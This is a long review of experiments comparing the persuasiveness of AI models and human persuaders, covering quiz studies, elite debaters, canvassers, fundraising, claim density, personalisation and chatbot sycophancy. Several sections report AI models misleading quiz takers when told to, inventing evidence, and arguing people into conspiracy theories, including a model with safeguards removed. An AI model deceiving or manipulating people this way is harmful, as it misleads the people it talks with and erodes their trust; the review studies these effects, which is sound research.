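| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

The first row is a weak test of persuasion because people taking the quiz alone already got about 70% of answers right, which left little room for either partner to raise their scores. The second row is more worrying because Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong answer, while human persuaders lowered it by 7.8, both compared with people taking the quiz alone. Claude was better than humans at both helping and misleading people, and its safety training did not stop it from misleading them when told to.

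Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points at the first question and fell by roughly one point with each further question, a trend that would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The humans' persuasiveness stayed level. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it were less willing to follow Claude afterwards. Human persuaders did not lose influence in this way. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that an AI's lead in a short exchange can be larger than its lead in a longer one, at least when the AI is often wrong.

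A follow-up experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave weaker results for AI. It included no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the types of question used in both experiments. DeepSeek was significantly ahead only when arguing for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. So AI models of that generation had at most a modest advantage over ordinary people with an incentive to persuade, and its size depended on the model and the task.

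### Finding people who are good at it

None of this tested AI against people with a proven talent for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited such people, gave them time to prepare and offered them money for winning. They ran the expert study's four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, filing their plans for each in advance.

Studies 1 and 3 used the same procedure. A listener, recruited through the survey site Prolific, gave an opinion on one of ten statements about British policy. Each statement included a drawback. One was for keeping the monarchy, despite the cost to taxpayers and the lack of an elected head of state. Others were about raising the pension age, allowing more immigration and returning objects such as the Parthenon Marbles. Software then randomly assigned the listener to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at that moment, or the control chat.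 The two parties alternated messages for at most ten turns, and the listener could stop after the second. Nobody told listeners whether their partner was human.

Across the experiments, the AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They were instructed to persuade mainly by providing information, and they faced four kinds of human opponent.

The first group of human persuaders was 132 ordinary Prolific workers, chosen to resemble the British population. They got the task with no notice, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus. They served as a baseline because earlier studies had mostly used people like them.

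The second group qualified for Study 1 through a three-week, four-round tournament involving 1,154 Prolific workers and 9,475 conversations. In each round, the workers who changed their listeners' views most advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to Study 1, and 87 took part. The idea for the tournament came from forecasting, where a small minority of amateurs, known as superforecasters, consistently do better than their peers.

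The third group consisted of 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they included four world champions and 11 continental champions. They had competed for almost nine years on average. The debaters also chose the policy positions by voting for those they expected to argue best, and every other group then had to use the same ones.

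The fourth group, in Study 3, was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations on behalf of various causes.

Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. For each conversation, the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI's. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50, which implies they were a little over half as effective as AI.

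| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours' paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

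All four leads are well outside the margin of error of about ±1.5 points. Talent and preparation clearly help people, since the world-class debaters had about 1.8 times the effect of ordinary workers, a difference of 3.6 points. But the AI's lead over the debaters was larger than that. The differences among the three expert groups are too small to rank them confidently. It is still striking that the canvassers, after 10,000 conversations on the job, did no better than amateurs who had come through an online tournament.

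### Could a few individuals still be better?

A group average might hide one or two people who are more persuasive than AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in Studies 1 and 2. Of the debaters, 43 returned for Study 2 after coaching. None of the individual estimates was above AI's average of 13.9 points in those two studies. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

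That result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the ordinary workers held only about eight conversations each and the coached debaters about 25, too few to measure an individual well. The statistical method therefore moved each person's estimate towards their group's average, which is sensible but makes outliers hard to find. When the researchers repeated the analysis without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates (the coached debaters were counted twice) were better than AI by the usual statistical test. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everybody had been exactly as good as AI. The analysis therefore gives no sign that anyone in the study was more persuasive than AI, though 275 people is a small sample in which to look for such a person.

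AI was also more persuasive than humans on each of the ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger with listeners who began by disagreeing. It led by 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 points at the 75th. Some of this difference is probably due to the limit of the scale, since a listener who starts at 85 out of 100 can move up only 15 points.

### Why the lead over debaters is both 4.6 and 6.0

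Hackenburg and colleagues give two figures for AI's lead over the elite debaters. The figures differ because they use different AI results. The debaters' result is 8.3 points above the control group in both.

The researchers got 4.6 by pooling AI's conversations from Studies 1, 2 and 3, in which its effect was about 12.9 points. They got 6.0 by using only those from Study 1, the experiment that included the debaters, in which AI's effect was about 14.3 points.

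The 6.0 figure shows more directly who won, because software randomly assigned listeners to the debaters or to those same AI conversations. The 4.6 figure partly compares the debaters with AI conversations from later experiments, but the table above uses it because it measures every human group against one common standard.

Pooling may have had the opposite effect for the canvassers, making AI's lead over them look larger than it was. AI's average was 13.9 points in the first two studies and about 12.9 with Study 3 included, so AI presumably did somewhat worse in Study 3, and its lead over the canvassers within that study would be smaller than 5.9. The researchers report no meaningful differences between the studies, so the adjustment is unlikely to be large. AI is ahead on either method, and the choice matters little unless someone wants to quote a single number.

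### Asking for money

Study 4 tested professional fundraisers at their usual work, asking people for money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, whose teams had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, listeners decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

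Claude again persuaded people to give more than human canvassers did. In the first version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that people who had talked with Claude gave 17.2 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more, a lead of 10.8 pence for AI. In their revised version of November 2026, the lead is 14.7 pence. In the first version, AI both persuaded more people to give and raised the average gift among those who gave. The canvassers did only slightly better than a chat about a neutral topic, with a margin of error that started at zero.

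Listeners also rated their partner on 14 questions about ways of encouraging a donation, such as helping the listener form a definite plan to give or stirring an emotion. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14, although the questions covered seven methods and its instructions covered only one of them. Listeners found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers take this as evidence that AI is better across a broad range of techniques, but the ratings could equally reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked a conversation rate everything about it highly.

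Linch's objection to the tiny stake has some merit. The average donor to the AppcoUK teams gave about £36, presumably of their own money, while a listener in Study 4 was dividing up a pound they had just received. The result shows that AI's advantage extends beyond opinion ratings, but not that AI would sign up more monthly donors.

### How far the conditions favoured the machine

The listeners were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, and many probably felt some obligation to read what their partner wrote. That applied to human partners too, so it can't explain AI's lead just by making listeners easier to persuade. But it may help the persuader who writes most, because a paid listener might finish a long message that an unpaid reader would abandon. In Study 1, slightly more listeners dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI before giving a final rating. Hackenburg and colleagues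 checked whether this could have produced the result, using a method that allows for the worst case, and AI's lead stayed above zero.

The persuaders were all strangers to the listeners, so they lacked one of the main advantages that people have over machines in ordinary life. A colleague who has been right before, or a sister who works in a hospital, starts an argument about health spending with credibility that an anonymous chat partner lacks. The researchers accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people whom the listener knows and trusts. This is probably a more serious limit than the small stake, because a study with a larger donation would still only test persuasion by strangers.

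The conversations also all took place in text. Competitive debaters train to speak, and canvassers are used to meeting people in person, where they can smile, notice boredom and change their approach. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that people might do better by voice or face to face, but they cite recent large studies that suggest the gain may be small. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In another, skilled and non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. These results make it less likely that the canvassers would have done much better on video, though neither study compared human persuaders with an AI.

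The chat interface also slowed people down. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker who answers voters by text message can often paste in a prepared reply, and eight hours of research would help a debater more if they could do the same. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and message length in Study 2, it only tied with the coached debaters, so faster humans might close part of the gap. They would still have to find the right passage in their notes for each listener, while the AI writes a new one almost instantly.

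## Why AI persuades more: the number of factual claims

In Study 1 of the expert study, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds per reply and wrote 54 words. The AI replied in under a second and wrote 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues think this difference in output explains much of AI's lead, because a persuader who writes more can present more facts. The idea came from an earlier, larger set of experiments.

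### The levers study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes conversational AI persuasive by comparing models and ways of instructing them in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (hereafter "the levers study"). The study consisted of three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. (Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so many presumably took part more than once.) Its best models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, are now well out of date, so its figures for how much AI can change people's views are dated, but its comparisons between methods are still useful.

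Participants talked with a model for up to ten turns. They could leave after two without losing any pay, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than the message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) further for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that reading moved people about 7 points and talking about 10. But seven turns with a chatbot presumably contain far more than 200 words, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of more text.

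The researchers also gave the models one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to supply facts and evidence, to tell stories, to point out that similar people already agreed, or to tie the policy to the listener's moral values. One used deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigning in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Another used techniques from debates in Parliament, and the last described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

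Prompting the model to use facts and evidence worked best, producing a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The next best prompt was only 1.4 points better than the basic one. Prompting the model to use deep canvassing or appeals to moral values worked less well than giving it no strategy.

To see why AI persuades more, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out every fact-checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations. It found 466,769, counting statements like "rents rose by 8% last year" but not value judgments like "everyone deserves a home". Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

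Prompts that led to more factual claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts, the uncertainty range was 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

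In a broader analysis of every combination of model, prompt and training, claim density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the experimental conditions could explain, and for 75% among models that had their developers' own training. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) rounds the first figure to "roughly half". That figure covers only differences between conditions, so it does not explain why one listener moved 30 points and the next did not move.

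### The cost in accuracy

Another model, with access to web search, rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50. Accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher:

- When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
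- The same version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.
- In the 500 conversations that a statistical model picked out as likely to be the most persuasive, the AI made 22 claims on average and about 30% were inaccurate. The average across the study was between five and six claims, with 16% inaccurate.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) goes a little too far in summarising this as the most persuasive arguments tending to be the least accurate, because the study compared models and prompts, not individual arguments. A model told to produce 25 facts may run out of ones it can reproduce reliably and start generating guesses. The errors would then be a side effect of quantity and would not themselves persuade anyone.

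Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points over the ordinary information prompt. The researchers found more convincing evidence across all the conditions, where the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they had allowed for the total number of claims. One kind of further training also made models more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness appears avoidable.

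### Coaching the debaters

If AI wins by using more facts, people might learn to do the same. In Study 2 of the expert study, 43 of the elite debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations from Study 1, marked with how far each listener's opinion had shifted, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

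When the debaters then argued the same issues again, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. That is an increase of about 1.6 claims, which implies a rise from roughly three to between four and five. The unconstrained AI made about 37.

The coached debaters' persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with a margin of error from –0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have had no effect. Their effect of 9.7 points was still the largest for any human group, and AI's lead was 4.1 points, down from 6.0 in Study 1. The debaters' gain accounts for only about half of that drop. The rest is presumably because AI scored a little lower in Study 2 and 13 debaters did not return.

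Eight hours of training is short compared with the debaters' nearly nine years of competitive experience, and longer training might do more. But they already knew how to use evidence, and although they could now see exactly what the AI did, they still had to type their arguments themselves.

### Slowing the AI down

In the other half of Study 2, the researchers limited the AI and changed nothing for the humans. They made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages to the length of the debaters' messages.

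The wait was easy to impose. Length was harder, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote too many or too few. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

target = (E – p × M) / (1 – p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. E is 51 words. Suppose a quarter of the conversations are finished and the model has averaged 60 words. The target for the rest is then (51 – 0.25 × 60) / 0.75 = 48 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. The model's actual final average was 55.

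The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained version, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way). Conversations were about as long as before (6.4 turns on average, against 6.5), so their length does not explain the drop in persuasiveness.

Claim density fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners also rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell by about half as much, and they found it more human-like. This pattern suggests that the constraint mainly removed information. The evidence is not entirely clear-cut, because people who learn less from a conversation may well enjoy it less too, and a wait of a minute and a half is annoying in itself.

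The experiment shows that AI's lead over humans depends on writing long replies quickly. Because the constrained AI's replies were both shorter and slower, we can't tell how much length and speed each contribute.

### What an R² of 0.89 shows

Hackenburg and colleagues then plotted 13 points, one for each human group and each AI condition in Studies 1 and 2, showing its average number of claims and its persuasive effect. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, on which going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A straight line fitted to these points accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

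That is a very close fit, and the human groups alone follow a line about as closely. But Studies 1 and 2 had only four human groups, and four points can easily fall near a line by chance.

A close fit between the number of claims and persuasion also does not show that the claims caused the persuasion. Groups that made more claims also wrote more words, and they may have covered more objections or seemed better prepared. Any of these differences could produce the same pattern. When the researchers analyzed claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, which supports the theory. The stronger evidence comes from the two experiments that randomly assigned how the AI behaved, through the constraint in Study 2 and the information prompt in the levers study. Even in these experiments, other things changed along with the number of claims, and neither study held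 length and speed fixed while varying only how many facts the AI used.

AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). This indirectly supports the theory, because new facts should matter most to people who have heard the fewest.

But the tie in Study 2 is hard to explain if only the number of claims matters. The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, even though the AI made about 12 claims and the debaters made fewer than five. Based on the difference between the two versions of the AI, the constrained one should have beaten the debaters by three or four points. So the debaters seem to have either persuaded people more with each claim or had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

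The researchers found similar, tentative evidence when they compared AI and human persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims. With the constrained AI included, humans were 1.4 points ahead, just short of statistical significance. Without it, they were 0.9 points behind, well within the margin of error. The first comparison is probably better because it includes an AI that made closer to a human number of claims. It suggests that AI persuades more because it makes more claims, and that a very good human debater may still be more persuasive per claim.

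### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. The simplest is that each claim adds a little to the case. If every claim added the same amount, the levers study's rate of 0.3 points per claim would mean that going from 12 claims to 37 added 7.5 points. The gain in Study 2 was 4.2. Later claims therefore probably add less than earlier ones, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

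Diminishing returns would also appear if most claims had no effect and a few happened to suit the listener. If, for illustration, each claim had a 5% chance of shifting a particular person's opinion, 12 claims would include at least one that did so 46% of the time, and 37 claims would 85% of the time. A persuader who knew which argument to pick would then hardly need the others. In the levers study, telling the model about the listener added less than half a point, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But knowing someone's age, party and first opinion is far from enough to tell which fact would change their mind.

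Alternatively, listeners may take a long list of facts as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. Psychologists generally find that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner. AI's effect did not fade proportionally faster than that of human persuaders, which is some evidence against this explanation, though both effects faded a great deal.

An experiment could help to separate these accounts by adding true but irrelevant facts to an argument. The added facts should make the argument more persuasive if listeners respond to the number of facts, but not if they need a fact that suits them.

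### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues, who ran the quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet out-persuaded paid humans, proposed that AI persuades by sounding more certain. In the chats, they counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximisers such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used more maximisers than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them.

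The researchers estimated how much of Claude's lead came from its use of maximisers by multiplying two relationships. Claude scored 0.15 higher on their measure of maximiser use, and each unit on that measure was associated with about 10 points more compliance, so maximisers would account for roughly 1.5 points. Even taken at face value, that is less than a fifth of Claude's total lead of about 8 points.

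Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans. When Liu and colleagues analysed all the features together, only maximisers remained statistically significant. But the estimated effect of word count was larger than that of maximisers, at 4.8 points, with an uncertainty range from –1.4 to 10.9. The quiz data are therefore compatible with Claude having an advantage because it wrote more.

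Later evidence counts against the theory that AI persuades more because its wording is more confident. Liu and colleagues noted that DeepSeek v3 used maximisers more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people. In the expert study, AI used fewer maximisers, boosters and hedges than human persuaders, and controlling for all three did not shrink its lead. Confident wording might still help in a trivia quiz, where there are two possible answers and little evidence to discuss, but it cannot explain why AI beats debaters on immigration or the pension age.

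Counting words from a list, such as "totally", is a crude way to measure conviction. A persuader who states 37 facts without expressing doubt sounds confident without using any of those words, so the number of claims may itself convey certainty.

### Whether the claims have to be true

In the expert study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered the fit across the 13 conditions from 0.89 to 0.75. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also equally associated with the feeling of having learned a lot.

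Listeners' suspicions were almost useless for identifying who was misleading them. Their ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the actual share of inaccurate claims. The question covered the whole conversation, so some people may have doubted a particular statistic and still judged their partner honest overall. They also had no obvious reason to check anything, since nothing in their own lives depended on the answer.

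Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so AI is not less truthful than people as a rule.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If false claims work as well as true ones, an AI should be able to argue people into false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the AI argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories as false. The results are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group, so they can't be compared directly with the persuasive effects above.

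The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects, a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9, and attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so OpenAI's safeguards made essentially no difference.

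In the first experiment, the truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

In the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the AI did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its earlier effect.

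Weaker arguments seem to account for more of the drop than the conversations in which the AI failed to follow its instructions, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to those failures. By their figures, if the AI had always followed its instructions but been only 64% as persuasive as before, the rise would have been about 7.6 points instead of 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4.3 points of the drop, and the failures for about 3.

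This result complicates the theory that AI persuades more because it makes more factual claims. Across both sides of the argument, the AI made about as many relevant claims per conversation under the truth rule (12.0) as without it (12.6), yet it became much worse at promoting falsehoods. Listeners may respond to how strongly a claim supports the conclusion even when they can't tell whether the claim is true. For example, an invented document that proves a plot supports belief in the plot more strongly than a real document that merely looks odd.

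Accurate facts can still mislead. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. The AI did this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Fact-checkers would struggle to catch this, because each statement may be correct.

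The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | –14.0 |

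Claude made up far less than Grok or Gemini and raised belief at least as much, so a model can promote a falsehood without constant lying. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this use, though the other three developers had not done so.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least straight away. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The correction also came from an AI arguing a case, only minutes after the first conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually not be corrected this way.

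The evidence is mixed on whether people like the misleading AI better. In the first two experiments, participants rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the AI arguing against the theory. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations where the model followed its instructions, the AI arguing against the theory got better ratings. The paper does not reconcile the two results.

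Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 points and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 points in each case, and neither increase was statistically significant. Nobody actually posted anything, but people seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately come to believe. If so, few of the people an AI persuades of a falsehood in individual conversations may be willing to pass it on.

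## What a machine learns from its conversations

An AI that persuades people by giving them 37 facts needs to know very little about them. But Harari assumes that the bot also learns about its opponent from each reply, which helps it "hone its arguments". The AI could tailor its case to what it learns about one person, which researchers call personalisation. Or its owner could train it on whatever worked in conversations with thousands of people.

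### What a chat gives away

Someone who argues with a chatbot about protest marches will usually say why they dislike them, and may mention a job, a family or a bad experience. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so it can use these details without a separate profile of the person. It can answer their actual objection, pick an example from their line of work, or drop a principle they evidently don't care about.

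In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models adapt their arguments to what a listener tells them. Another language model played the listeners, each with a detailed profile that the persuader could not see. In one conversation, the listener mentioned being a lab technician, and the persuader used this to help them separate a metaphor from reality. In another, the listener complained that a protest blocked traffic and bothered their friends, so the persuader stopped arguing from principle and explained what protests achieve in practice.

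Showing the persuaders the full profile raised their persuasion scores in debates by 18% on average. An inaccurate profile had little effect. The researchers also trained a separate model to guess the profile from the conversation, and its guesses improved the results too.

The same AI model played the listeners and judged the outcome, so these results don't show any human changing their mind. Five people did hold 50 conversations, which were then repeated with simulated versions of the same people, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50. The test is therefore decent evidence that models can pick up personal details and use them, but weak evidence that doing so persuades real people.

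### Customised arguments and real listeners

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of telling the AI about its listener:

- They put the listener's starting opinion, and the listener's own written explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with that information plus nine further items, such as age, party, ideology and trust in AI.
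- They gave the same information to a second model, whose job was to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.64. None added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average condition in the study moved people by 9.4 points, so knowing the listener added about a twentieth of that.

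*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from customising messages or holding a conversation. It reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to change each participant's view in one of four ways: a generic message, one customised with the participant's survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that asked questions and offered no arguments. Most of the methods moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The customised message did about as well as the generic one, and the interview was often the weakest.

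The experiments could reliably detect a difference between methods of at least about 1.5 to 2 points. An advantage of 0.43 points would have been far too small to detect, so the two studies agree quite well.

Argyle and colleagues also compared the texts. The customised messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but when another model summarised each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries overlapped almost completely. The researchers wanted this, because they were testing customisation separately from the quality of the argument. But it means GPT-4 mostly presented the same case in different words, and a reader who rejects the case will probably reject both versions.

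The paper notes two possible limits to this result. Some information that is hard to obtain might matter more than demographics and party. Personal details might also work only between two humans, because using them creates a bond.

### A chatbot that gives way

During a conversation, an AI can adapt to the human, who can also change the AI's position. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each a topic from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for children. A control group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. For half of them, the model also received a profile of the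 participant: age, education, occupation, a one-sentence self-description, answers to survey questions and their written opinion on the topic.

| Group | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the chatbot moved 1.20 points on a five-point scale without the profile and 1.46 with it. The gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, mostly because the chatbot moved. It usually ended up near the middle of the scale and did not change sides.

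According to the study's summary, human opinions barely shifted, but this is relative to people who had also just read an opposing argument, so it shows how much debating adds to reading. With just over 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the levers study. The measure also ignores direction, so hardening a view by one point counts the same as softening it by one point.

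If anything, personalisation seems to have made the chatbot slightly more accommodating. But the difference between 1.20 and 1.46 is small enough to be due to chance, and so is the difference between the two groups of people.

This experiment shows that at least some bots can be persuaded, contrary to Harari's claim. Developers train chatbots to satisfy users, which tends to make the chatbots sycophantic, or too ready to agree. A propagandist would have to write instructions that overcome this sycophancy, as the makers of the Proposition 86 bots apparently did.

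But there isn't much to gain from persuading a chatbot. To find GPT-4o's final position, the researchers gave it the transcript and asked it to rate its agreement and write an argument. That rating depended on the objections in the transcript. The model itself had not changed, so the next person to start a conversation would get its original position. Persuading a human opponent can have a wider effect, because it may affect what that person tells others.

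Some of the chatbot's apparent concessions may also have been politeness. When one participant said that selling people's location data felt "dystopian", the model replied that it understood the concern and that such collection could feel intrusive. The software that labelled each turn of the conversations counted this as a change of stance, though a canvasser would say much the same before continuing to argue for the original position.

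### Why personal data helps in some experiments

Several other experiments do report gains from personal data. Some of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The best-known result, from Salvi and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so it reflects the change of persuader as well as the data. Other studies asked people how persuasive a message seemed rather than measuring whether it persuaded them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on conversations about charity in which changing the AI's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

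How much personalisation helps probably also depends on the subject. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier experiments with 1,788 people in which personalised messages from ChatGPT about exercise, protecting the environment and giving to charity beat generic ones. The best reason to take up running differs between a lonely person and one with high blood pressure, but the best argument about the pension age may be much the same for both.

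Personalisation can also make a message less persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money in one of its two studies and made no difference in the other. An AI that has to guess who it is talking to will sometimes guess wrong, so on average it will gain less from personalisation than an AI with accurate information.

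We should also expect a profile to make little difference in conversations because the listener has usually explained what they think by the second turn, and an AI without a profile can respond to that. Comparing AIs with and without a profile therefore measures the value of having this information a minute or two earlier. This cannot explain the result for Argyle and colleagues' single messages, but it may explain why even the listener's own written reasons added so little in the levers study.

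The value of adapting during a conversation is still largely unmeasured. A good test would compare an AI that reads the listener's replies with one that sends prepared messages of the same length, whatever the listener writes.

### When in a conversation people move

If an AI improved its case greatly as it learned about the listener, we might expect its later messages to have the largest effect. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) looked at this by asking people to rate their agreement after every message from GPT-5, not just at the start and end. Most conversations had four turns.

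The researchers used software to sort 84 of these records into groups with similar patterns. In one group of 44 people, opinions ended only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 people's opinions moved by about 44 points. They shifted a lot at first, then drifted partway back and settled.

These groups aren't necessarily two natural types of person, because this kind of sorting software produces groups from almost any data. Moore and colleagues say that theirs mainly reflect how far people moved overall. Rating the same statement repeatedly may also encourage people to stick to an answer. Still, Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern using another method. In their debates, the share of human turns showing a change of stance fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each turn.

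We would expect people's views to shift early in a conversation if the first few facts account for most of the persuasion. This early shift doesn't prove that the AI learned nothing, because people are harder to persuade once they have accepted the arguments they find convincing and rejected the others.

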